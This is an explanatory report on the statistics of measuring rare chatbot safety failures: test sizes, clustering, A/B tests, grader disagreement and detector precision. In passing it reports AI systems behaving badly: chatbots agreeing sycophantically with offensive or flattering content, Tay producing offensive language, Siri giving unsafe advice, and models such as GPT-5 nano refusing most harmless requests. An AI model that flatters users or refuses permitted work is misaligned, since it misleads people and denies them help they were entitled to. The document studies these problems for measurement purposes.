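When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−pn), and e⁻³ is almost exactly 0.05. So pn ≈ 3, and the upper bound is

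p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, as long as the reports covered more than 30 patients.

If a chatbot has no failures in 1,000 test prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000. At that rate, it would produce 3 million failures in a billion turns. The true rate could be far lower, but the test can't show that it is. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt in the test, so a deployer who wants a bound for production traffic has to test a random sample of it.

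A random sample of 1,000 turns can easily miss a real problem. OpenAI measured 39 hateful replies per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, so a sample of that size would have had about a 68% chance of containing none. Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide occurred in 3.7 turns per 100,000, so a sample would have needed about 81,000 turns for a 95% chance of including at least one case.

Kaur calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would pass tests of different sizes with no failures:

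| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur uses these figures partly to defend safety tests against critics who think them nearly worthless. Suppose someone thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts with no failures, they should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that probability only to 44%. A test with a few hundred prompts is therefore quite informative about common failures but almost uninformative about rare ones.

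The usual error bar makes a test with no failures look more conclusive than it is. For a failure rate p̂ observed over n items, the textbook 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). When there are no failures, p̂ is zero and the interval has zero width, as though the test had proved that the model never fails. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays wider than zero when there are no failures, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a starting belief about the rate.

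The same problem affects much larger tests when failures are rare, because the interval's reliability depends more on the number of failures in the sample than on the number of replies. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 5,000 replies has a 61% chance of containing no failures, so the textbook 95% interval will miss the true rate at least 61% of the time.

Treating an upper bound as a best estimate can also mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people who use 95% bounds in later calculations to be cautious can make worse decisions. Suppose a grader checks each of 1,000 replies for ten kinds of failure and finds none. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.3% for each kind, and these add up to 3%. But the test found no failures of any kind in 1,000 replies, so the bound for all ten together is still 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events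 have been Observed* similarly objects that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities.

A Bayesian analysis can give a best estimate of the failure rate, but when a test finds no failures, that estimate depends heavily on the starting belief. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimate after 1,000 clean replies is about 0.1%. Another common "neutral" starting belief, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that. Real information, such as the previous version's failure rate, is a better starting point, though a new version may have new faults.

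### How far a self-driving car has to drive

Engineers met the same problem with self-driving cars. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of test driving are needed to show that such cars are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than theirs. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report was published, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

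That calculation assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Such an estimate requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, however rare deaths are, and at the human rate the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. Showing with 80% power that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles.

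The figure of 96 failures also applies to chatbots. To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20%, a deployer needs about 960,000 labelled replies. To estimate the rate of GPT-5.4's unsafe replies about self-harm with the same precision, it would need about 2.6 million.

The number of test miles needed depends on the safety target. Using a different target, Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, found that only millions of miles would be enough in California, China and the United States as a whole. Sweden, where human drivers already have very few fatal crashes, would need 1.9 billion miles.

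Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety by test driving before release. Most of the evidence since then has come from cars already carrying passengers. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on comparable roads. A difference that large takes far fewer miles to confirm than a 20% improvement. Safety is harder to establish from deaths alone, since even 220 million miles without one would fall short of the 275 million RAND said were needed.

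Common events can be measured much sooner. Waymo (2026) reached statistical significance in Atlanta after 5.4 million miles for airbag deployments and for crashes with any injury. It calculated that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance. A driver with that average has a 30% chance of having none, so having no such crashes in Atlanta would have been weak evidence that Waymo was safer than a human driver.

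A large chatbot can produce a billion turns in a few hours, which gives its deployer an advantage over a car company. After release, labelling the replies limits testing more than collecting them does. Before release, the new version has no production traffic, so the deployer is in much the same position as Google with its test fleet.

### Many replies from few people

All these formulas treat replies as independent, but failures tend to cluster among a few users. When they do, a test needs more replies than the formulas give.

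Suppose each user contributes m replies, each with variance σ², and any two replies to the same user have a correlation of ρ. The variance of that user's total is mσ² from the individual replies plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. If the replies were independent, it would be just mσ². Dividing the first by the second gives the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

A deployer multiplies the textbook sample size by the design effect. With 10 replies per user and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 1.9, so the test needs about 447,000 replies per arm instead of 235,000. With 50 replies per user, the design effect is 5.9 and the test needs nearly 1.4 million replies per arm. At a correlation of 1, extra replies from the same user add no information.

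Users don't all send the same number of messages, and heavy users make the problem worse. Zhou and colleagues give a formula that allows for this. It needs only each user's number of turns, N, and number of failures, S. If R is the overall failure rate, we can write it as

h = Var(S − R·N) / (mean of N)²,

and the test needs 2h × 2.80² / δ² users per arm. S − R·N is how many more failures a user had than their number of turns would predict, so the variance is large when failures pile up on a few people. In one real test at Apple, the textbook formula had called for one week of data and the corrected one called for four. In a simulation, a test that ignored the correlation raised false alarms 11.4% of the time instead of 5%.

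Taking fewer turns from each user avoids most of this. If a deployer picks 235,000 turns at random from a billion turns by 20 million users, only about 1% of the sampled turns will share a user with another sampled turn. A trial with a few thousand users needs many turns from each user to reach the same total.

Test prompts cluster too, since their writers often make many variants of one template. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by drawing sets of 100 maths problems and scoring one model on each set. With 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across sets. With 10 templates and 10 variants of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The interval for a safety test with 1,000 prompts from 20 templates could be too narrow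 for the same reason.

Miller found that correcting for groups of related questions made the standard error about three times larger on one reading test, but only 10% larger on another. The increase depends on how closely the questions in a group resemble each other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A deployer who planned a test using such an underestimate would need roughly three to six times as many items.

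Sampling several responses to one prompt also creates clusters. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early version of its chatbot. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. It didn't publish the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out what share of all responses were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

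Sampling several answers to the same prompt helps identify which prompts are risky. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one answer per prompt gave the same verdict as the majority of 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and three answers raised this to 95%. But a majority verdict still counts a prompt as safe if it draws a harmful reply one time in ten. For estimating an overall failure rate from a fixed number of answers, new prompts are usually better than repeated ones.

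### Many categories and changing traffic

A deployer usually tracks more than one kind of failure. Suppose it compares two versions of a chatbot on 20 categories, such as hate, harassment and bad medical advice, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. If the categories are independent and the two versions have the same failure rates, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

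The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of categories. This lowers the threshold for each category to 0.25% and raises the 1.96 in the sample-size formula to about 3.02. The deployer then needs 1.9 times as much data per category, or about 450,000 replies per arm in the running example. Without the extra data, the deployer will get fewer false alarms but miss more real failures, which isn't worth it when a missed failure could hurt someone.

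Another option is to limit the consequences of false alarms. *AgentX* (2026) describes an automated system for testing changes to a recommender system, with many "guardrails", or measures that a change must not make worse. The system judges each test mainly on the guardrails in its own area, plus a few shared ones. A severe deterioration blocks the change, but a moderate one sends it to a human reviewer. This seems well suited to chatbots, because a reviewer can read the flagged replies and check them for problems.

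Traffic also changes from week to week. Suppose a chatbot fails only on requests for fiction, which make up 10% of turns, and it fails on 10 in 10,000 of them. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If fiction rises to 20% of turns during the school holidays, the overall rate doubles even though the chatbot hasn't changed. A deployer comparing this month with last month could wrongly blame the latest update.

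An A/B test avoids this mistake by running both versions in the same weeks, so both get the same mix of requests. But the result only covers those weeks, and a version that did well in July could do worse when students return in September.

### What an A/B test can settle

An A/B test is very good at showing that a new version caused a common change in behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes seven-day tests of Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of eight new models increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Because Meta assigned users at random, differences between users or weeks are unlikely to explain gains of that size.

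A result of "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence. As the earlier example showed, even a test with a million ratings per arm could easily miss a tenfold rise in a failure that starts at 1 in 10,000. To rule out harm, a deployer should decide beforehand how large an increase it would tolerate, then check whether the upper end of the confidence interval stays below that. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. It often needs a lot of data, but a small test will produce a wide interval, which is harder to mistake for evidence of safety.

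More data won't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A larger test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably have shown more precisely that users liked it. OpenAI's expert testers did better at spotting the problem because sycophancy was common enough for a few people to notice. They would have been little help in finding rare failures, since someone who reads 500 replies has only about a 5% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000.

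### Choosing a better outcome

Average ratings dilute rare failures, but an A/B test can compare other measures. The deployer could count user reports, how often people leave after a reply, or failures in a labelled sample from each arm. The table compares these measures for the same rise in failures, from 1 to 2 in 10,000 replies. It assumes that 30% of ordinary replies and 80% of failures are the last in a conversation, and that users report 10% of failures and wrongly report 5 in every 100,000 other replies.

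| Outcome | Old version | New version | Turns needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, with 4% of turns rated | 4.2000 | 4.1997 | 6.3 billion |
| Share of replies after which the user leaves | 30.005% | 30.010% | 1.3 billion |
| User reports per 100,000 turns | 6 | 7 | 10 million |
| Labelled failures per 10,000 turns | 1 | 2 | 235,000 |

Abandonment works better than ratings mainly because the deployer can observe it on every turn. The signal is still badly diluted, because people leave for many ordinary reasons, most often because they got what they wanted. Nie and colleagues tracked a similar signal, whether the user replied within ten minutes, and found that such behavioural data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

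User reports are much better than ratings for detecting rare failures because users rarely file them when nothing is wrong. A test based on reports needs 10 million turns per arm, which a medium-sized service can manage. But, as with ratings, the comparison is fair only if users of both versions are equally willing to report a failure.

Labelled samples need the fewest turns, but someone has to pay for the labels. If an automated grader costs one cent per reply, labelling both arms costs about $4,700, which is trivial for a large company. (The calculation also assumes that the grader makes no mistakes, which matters a great deal when nearly every reply is acceptable.)

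The deployer can also reduce the dilution by leaving out turns that the change could not have affected. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) discusses this approach. Suppose all the failures occur in the 1% of turns where users raise a sensitive subject. The change then raises the failure rate in those turns from 1% to 2% and lowers their mean rating by 0.03 points, compared with 0.0003 across all turns. The test now needs about 25,000 ratings per arm from sensitive turns. Collecting them takes about 63 million turns, a hundredth of the original number. The deployer should select turns based on the user's message and the conversation before the two versions diverge, because selecting them based on the replies could bias the comparison.

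Statistical methods can also make the ratings less noisy. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports A/B tests of coding assistants with at least 150 user ratings per version. Adding a model that predicted how users would have rated other conversations gave more significant results. If a similar method halved the standard deviation, the deployer would need a quarter as many ratings, which is still 63 million per arm in the running example.

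Even labelled samples become impractical if the failure is rare enough. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 per 100 million replies, a deployer would need about 2.35 billion labelled replies per arm. At a cent per label, the two arms would cost $47 million. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) call direct sampling highly inefficient for such failures and propose concentrating computation on partly written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure.

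## Deciding which replies count as offensive or unsafe

The deployer has to write down which replies count as failures, and changing that definition changes the offence rate even if the chatbot's replies stay the same. People also often apply the same written rule differently, whereas the calculations so far have assumed that a grader can tell a failing reply from an acceptable one.

### How a policy becomes a label

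A deployer starts with a written policy, which might forbid demeaning people for their religion. It divides the policy into categories, such as hate and self-harm, and may add severity levels so that a mild insult counts less than a threat. It then writes instructions with examples for the graders, who may be staff, crowdworkers or a language model. If several graders label each reply, the deployer also needs a rule for combining their labels.

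OpenAI's guides to mental health conversations, which it calls "taxonomies", describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad replies look like, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI uses the guides both to train its models and to measure the results, so anything they leave out could be missing from both the training and the measurements.

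In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), from Google and two universities, gave raters a longer form with 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and endorsements. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall label was "unsafe", so a chatbot could get that label for encouraging violence or for promoting a brand. The rule also magnifies mistakes. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of questions at random would call about 28% (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of harmless conversations unsafe.

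The rule for combining graders' answers matters just as much. Suppose 20% of people would find a certain reply offensive, and five randomly chosen people label it. If the rule requires a majority, the reply will count as offensive about 6% of the time. If two votes are enough, that rises to 26%, and if one vote is enough, to 67%. For borderline replies like this one, the voting rule alone can change the measured offence rate more than tenfold.

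### How context changes a label

Suppose a user writes a slur and calls immigrants vermin, and the chatbot replies, "I agree." A grader who sees only the reply will find nothing wrong with it, but one who also sees the user's message will probably label the reply as hate. If the user had earlier asked the chatbot to act as a bigot's friend in a scene for a play, some policies would allow the reply and others wouldn't.

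Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, used "I agree with you!" as an example of a reply that is unsafe only in context. They divided chatbot failures into three kinds:

- An *instigator* produces harmful content itself. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016 and shut down because of its offensive language.
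- A *yea-sayer* goes along with harmful content from the user. When researchers told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied, "Heck women:(".
- An *impostor* gives unsafe advice as if it were an expert. In one test, a person taking the opioid OxyContin asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that they could drink until then.

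A list of banned words can catch some instigators, but it would have missed Siri's reply. A grader needs to see the user's message to catch a yea-sayer and may need medical knowledge to catch an impostor.

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how often language models agree with offensive comments. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half of which ended in a comment that a classifier had marked as offensive. DialoGPT and GPT-3 each wrote a reply to every thread. Five crowdworkers judged whether each comment or reply was offensive and whether it agreed with earlier comments. Either label applied if at least two of the five chose it.

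When Reddit users replied to offensive comments, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for inoffensive comments. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. DialoGPT probably learned this tendency from the Reddit threads it was trained on. Although its developers had removed threads containing offensive phrases from the training data, it still generated insults in ordinary words. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity.

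The researchers then tested several models, including Blender, a predecessor of BlenderBot 3, on 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. Two annotators labelled the replies, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Model | Offensive replies | Replies agreeing with the offensive comment |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| DialoGPT, retrained on safe and neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% |
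| Blender | 13.6% | 26.0% |

Blender was the least offensive of these models but the most likely to agree with an offensive comment, often with openers such as "I know right?". If offensive replies and agreement with offensive comments had both counted as failures, its failure rate would have been at least 26%, nearly double its offence rate. These models are obsolete, but the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 had a similar fault.

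### How much people disagree

The DICES project set out to measure disagreement about safety. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation, but Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups to rate the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Of the ratings from the remaining 104 people, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

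Google's safety experts had also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of the raters on 34% of them. In 30%, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and in 4% the reverse. Switching from the majority's labels to the experts' would therefore raise the unsafe rate by 26 percentage points without any change in the chatbot.

How much raters agreed with each other also varied with their backgrounds. On one measure, Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than members of other groups did. On two others, white raters agreed with each other most and multiracial raters least. These results don't show that any group was stricter than another, and each group had only 13 to 25 members. But Aroyo and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and others that found significant differences between the toxicity ratings of African American and LGBTQ raters and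 those of people in neither group.

Specialists disagree as well. For its October 2025 work, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, which kappa corrects for:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the clinicians called half the replies undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. With a more lopsided split it would be lower.

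Correcting for chance agreement between graders matters most when failures are rare. Two graders who each flag a random 1% of replies will agree on about 98% of all replies, but their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) will be about zero.

The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This comparison is probably more reliable than either model's failure rate, because a strict or lenient clinician would usually apply the same standard to both models.

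### How well model graders match people

On some safety labels, language models now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether replies broke a particular rule, with two assigned to each of 90 replies. The model grader agreed with the people 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). *Chain of Risk* (2026) used a five-point severity scale to score the reasoning that models wrote before answering. Model graders and people gave exactly the same score 84.7% of the time, and pairs of people did so 80.9% of the time. The samples had only 90 and 80 examples, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be chance.

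Other tests show weaker agreement. In *IndicSafe* (2026), bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of GPT-4o's safety labels on replies in South Asian languages, and kappa was 0.64. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised it to 0.67. This small rise leaves most of the disagreement unexplained, though the researchers took it as a sign that many of the differences were borderline cases.

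A model's labels can also agree with people's most of the time while its errors lean in one direction. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini relabel about 7,800 machine-written texts about identity groups that people had already labelled. It matched the human labels 86.4% of the time, but it marked 748 non-hateful texts as hateful and only 270 hateful texts as non-hateful. With a recall of 92% and a precision of 82%, it would count about 12% more hateful texts than the human labellers did. The overcount would be proportionally far larger in production traffic, where nearly every reply is acceptable.

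The grader's accuracy also varied with the group the text was about. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.75 for texts about Asian people. If a deployer used this grader to compare offence rates across groups, the differences would partly reflect the grader's uneven accuracy.

Some graders are much worse. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three language models to grade about 280,000 replies across 15 benchmarks, some of which tested knowledge rather than safety. All three gave the same label only about 22% of the time. Three graders choosing yes or no at random would all agree 25% of the time. Two of the models were small, which may explain much of the disagreement. Good results for one grader are therefore little reason to trust another, and deployers should check their own grader against human labels.

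Even a consistent grader can apply the wrong rule. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.868 on its challenging prompts about hate, where 1 means that no reply failed. Staff traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and OpenAI's policy allows such translations.

### Harms that build up over a conversation

A grader who judges one reply at a time can miss harms that develop gradually, such as a student's growing dependence on a chatbot companion. OpenAI's standard tests label only the last reply in a fixed conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes newer tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user keeps talking to the chatbot and a grader labels every reply the chatbot gives. Unlike a stored conversation, the simulated user can react to what a new model writes,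 but it may not behave like a person in distress.

The two kinds of test can give different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced. On fixed self-harm prompts, the new model scored 0.934 and the old one 0.937, which is not a significant difference. In simulated conversations, the new model scored 0.901 and the old one 0.967, so the share of unsafe replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the new model on real users. It released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have been unrealistically difficult, or the online test may have been too small to detect a rare failure.

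Sometimes the user's intent becomes clear only gradually. A question about which medicines are dangerous together is ordinary on its own, but alarming after an hour of talk about having no reason to live. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests that use conversations like this, where typically no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI also ran the tests with a safeguard that gives the model safety signals from the user's other conversations.

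These tests still check for replies that break a policy, so a conversation with no such replies passes even if the user ends up isolated from their friends.

### Refusing too much

A chatbot that refused every request would have an offence rate of zero, so deployers also need to measure over-refusal. Graders must then judge the request as well as the reply, and they can disagree about either.

The trade-off between avoiding hateful text and answering prompts can be large. Becker and colleagues sent nine models 1,836 prompts each, half asking for negative text about an identity group and half for positive or neutral text. Two-thirds of the prompts came inside a "jailbreak", a passage designed to make a model ignore its rules. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model declined 6 prompts and wrote 1,253 hateful texts, while GPT-5 nano wrote none but declined 1,521 prompts.

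GPT-5 nano answered only 315 prompts, so it must have declined at least 603 of the 918 positive or neutral ones, or about 66%. But 612 of those 918 came inside a jailbreak, so the model may have answered almost every plain harmless request and refused almost everything in a jailbreak. Its over-refusal rate could therefore be close to zero or about two-thirds, depending on whether a harmless request inside a jailbreak still counts as harmless.

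OpenAI now plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra did better on this pair of measures than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. Reporting both is much more informative than reporting safety alone, because a developer can't then make a model look better just by having it refuse more.

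### Why a company's figures don't match over time

The hate scores OpenAI has published for some of its models vary widely. All of them come from challenging prompts, and a higher score is better. OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 Instant a score of 0.897 in November 2025, which the table compares with figures it published in March 2026, May and August.

| Model | Nov 2025 | Mar 2026 | May 2026 | Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
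| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.897 | 0.959 | 0.923 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | 0.868 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | – | 0.827 | 1.000 |

GPT-5.5 Instant appeared to fail on 17% of the hate prompts in May and on none in August. The gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 was 9 percentage points in March and 2 in May.

In its system cards, OpenAI advises against directly comparing scores from different cards, because its policies, graders, datasets and other details change. It may also have updated an older model since publishing that model's first score. The categories change too. Harassment and personal data were on the November list but not the August one. OpenAI doesn't publish enough detail for outsiders to work out how much each change affected the scores.

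The test behind the August figures also appears to be small. The six models in that comparison scored 1.000, 0.982 or 0.965 on hate, which are the scores that zero, one or two failures would give on a set of 57 prompts. By the rule of three, a model with a perfect score on 57 prompts could still fail on up to about 5% of prompts of that kind.

Comparisons within one card are much more reliable, since OpenAI runs the same test on the old and new models. A deployer can also keep a sample of old replies and relabel them whenever its policy changes. Suppose last year's replies had 40 failures per 100,000 under the old policy and have 60 under the new one. If this year's model also has 60 under the new policy, the stricter definition explains the rise from 40, and the chatbot is no worse.

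### One standard or several

Some people argue that a deployer should apply one standard to everyone. A single standard treats users alike and makes it possible to compare versions of a chatbot. The good agreement in *EUDAIMONIA* also suggests that people can be fairly consistent when they judge a reply against one specific rule. Some failures are harmful whatever the audience thinks of them. Dinan and colleagues point out that bad expert advice often does measurable damage, such as physical injury.

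What counts as "safe language" varies between cultures and individuals and can change over time. For example, one socialbot read out a newspaper article about Santa Claus being dead, which is harmless to an adult but could upset a child. OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18.

When a majority vote decides whether a reply is offensive, the people it is about can be outvoted. Suppose a reply demeans a group that makes up 10% of raters. If 90% of that group and 10% of the other raters find it offensive, only 18% of all raters object, so the reply will usually pass.

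Which side is right depends partly on why raters disagree. If they are careless or the instructions are vague, better instructions and more raters should reduce the disagreement. If they sincerely hold different views, a single offence rate hides those differences however many raters the deployer hires. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to tell the two apart. The deployer can partly check by asking the same people to label the same replies again a few weeks later. Raters who contradict their earlier labels are adding noise. If raters repeat their labels but still disagree with each other, they probably have different standards, and the deployer could report a separate offence rate for each group or the share of raters who objected to each reply. A single standard is easiest to defend for dangerous advice and threats, and hardest for jokes about religion or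 politics.

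## Finding rare failures in conversation logs

Once a deployer has decided which replies count as failures, it can search its production logs for them. It draws a random sample of turns, removes names, addresses and other identifying details, and runs a detector on the sample. The detector is a program, often a small language model, that flags likely failures. People or a stronger model then review some of the flagged replies, and the deployer uses their verdicts to estimate the failure rate for all its traffic.

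### Why most flagged replies are harmless

Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 of every 10,000 replies, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 90% of failures and 1% of acceptable replies. In a million replies, it flags 90 of the 100 failures and 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable replies. Its precision is therefore 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%, and a reviewer has to read about 112 flagged replies to find one real failure.

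For a failure rate q, a recall r and a false-alarm rate f, the formula is

precision = r·q / (r·q + f·(1 − q)).

The table gives the precision of a detector with 90% recall.

| True failure rate | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |

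Better recall hardly improves precision when failures are rare. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a failure and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, only about 1% of its flags will be correct, even if it catches every failure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to measure how common rule-breaking posts are each day. Because better recall does so little for precision, Pinterest tunes the model's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping recall above a set minimum.

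A company can report a tiny false-alarm rate and still be wrong fairly often when it acts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. But its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives its enforcement precision as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about 8–9% of its actions were mistakes.

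Passing the flagged replies to a second, better grader raises precision. If this grader also has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, it keeps 81 of the 90 real failures and about 100 of the harmless replies. Precision rises to 45%, recall falls to 81%, and the more expensive grader labels only 1% of the turns. This assumes that the two graders make unrelated mistakes. Both may wrongly flag a villain's speech in a story, so the gain is usually smaller.

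*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system of this kind built at Microsoft. It flags replies that show any of eight behaviours that might harm users psychologically, such as claiming to have emotions or begging the user to stay. People checked flagged replies from two sets of real conversations. Precision was 97% for conversations linked to delusions and about 76% for conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. With the first stage alone, it was 66% and 38%. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where these behaviours are less common.

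On WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the first stage cut calls to the expensive grader by 97%. The two-stage system flagged 1.5% of replies, while the expensive grader alone flagged 0.4%. This is odd because the system is supposed to flag only replies that the expensive grader also flags. Neither figure should be read as a failure rate.

Sharma and colleagues used two models to screen 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for potential disempowerment. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations and kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. A larger model then graded those that remained. About 0.076% of all conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

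The study's confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for the grader's mistakes. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, which is good agreement but weak evidence of accuracy in a category this rare. If the model wrongly raised 1 conversation in 2,000 to "severe", about two-thirds of the severe cases would be false alarms.

### Subtracting the false alarms

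A deployer that knows how often its detector is wrong can try to correct for it. The share of turns that the detector flags, m, consists of real failures and false alarms:

m = r·q + f·(1 − q).

Solving for the true failure rate gives

q = (m − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model graders, with r and f measured on human-labelled examples.

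In the running example, the detector flags 1.0089% of turns. The correction gives (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.0001, the true failure rate. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the deployer thought the false-alarm rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, it would get a failure rate of 12 in 10,000, about twelve times the true rate, and if it thought the false-alarm rate was 1.1%, it would get a negative failure rate of −10 in 10,000.

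To estimate this failure rate to within 20%, the deployer would have to know f to within about 0.002 percentage points, which would take human labels on about 120 million acceptable replies. Labelling 960,000 random turns by hand would give the same precision without a detector.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same difficulty, where the rate being estimated is much higher. Of 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had missed 13 of 221 people with HIV and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 without it. Correcting for these errors gives an estimate of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from measuring the false-alarm rate on only 32 people.

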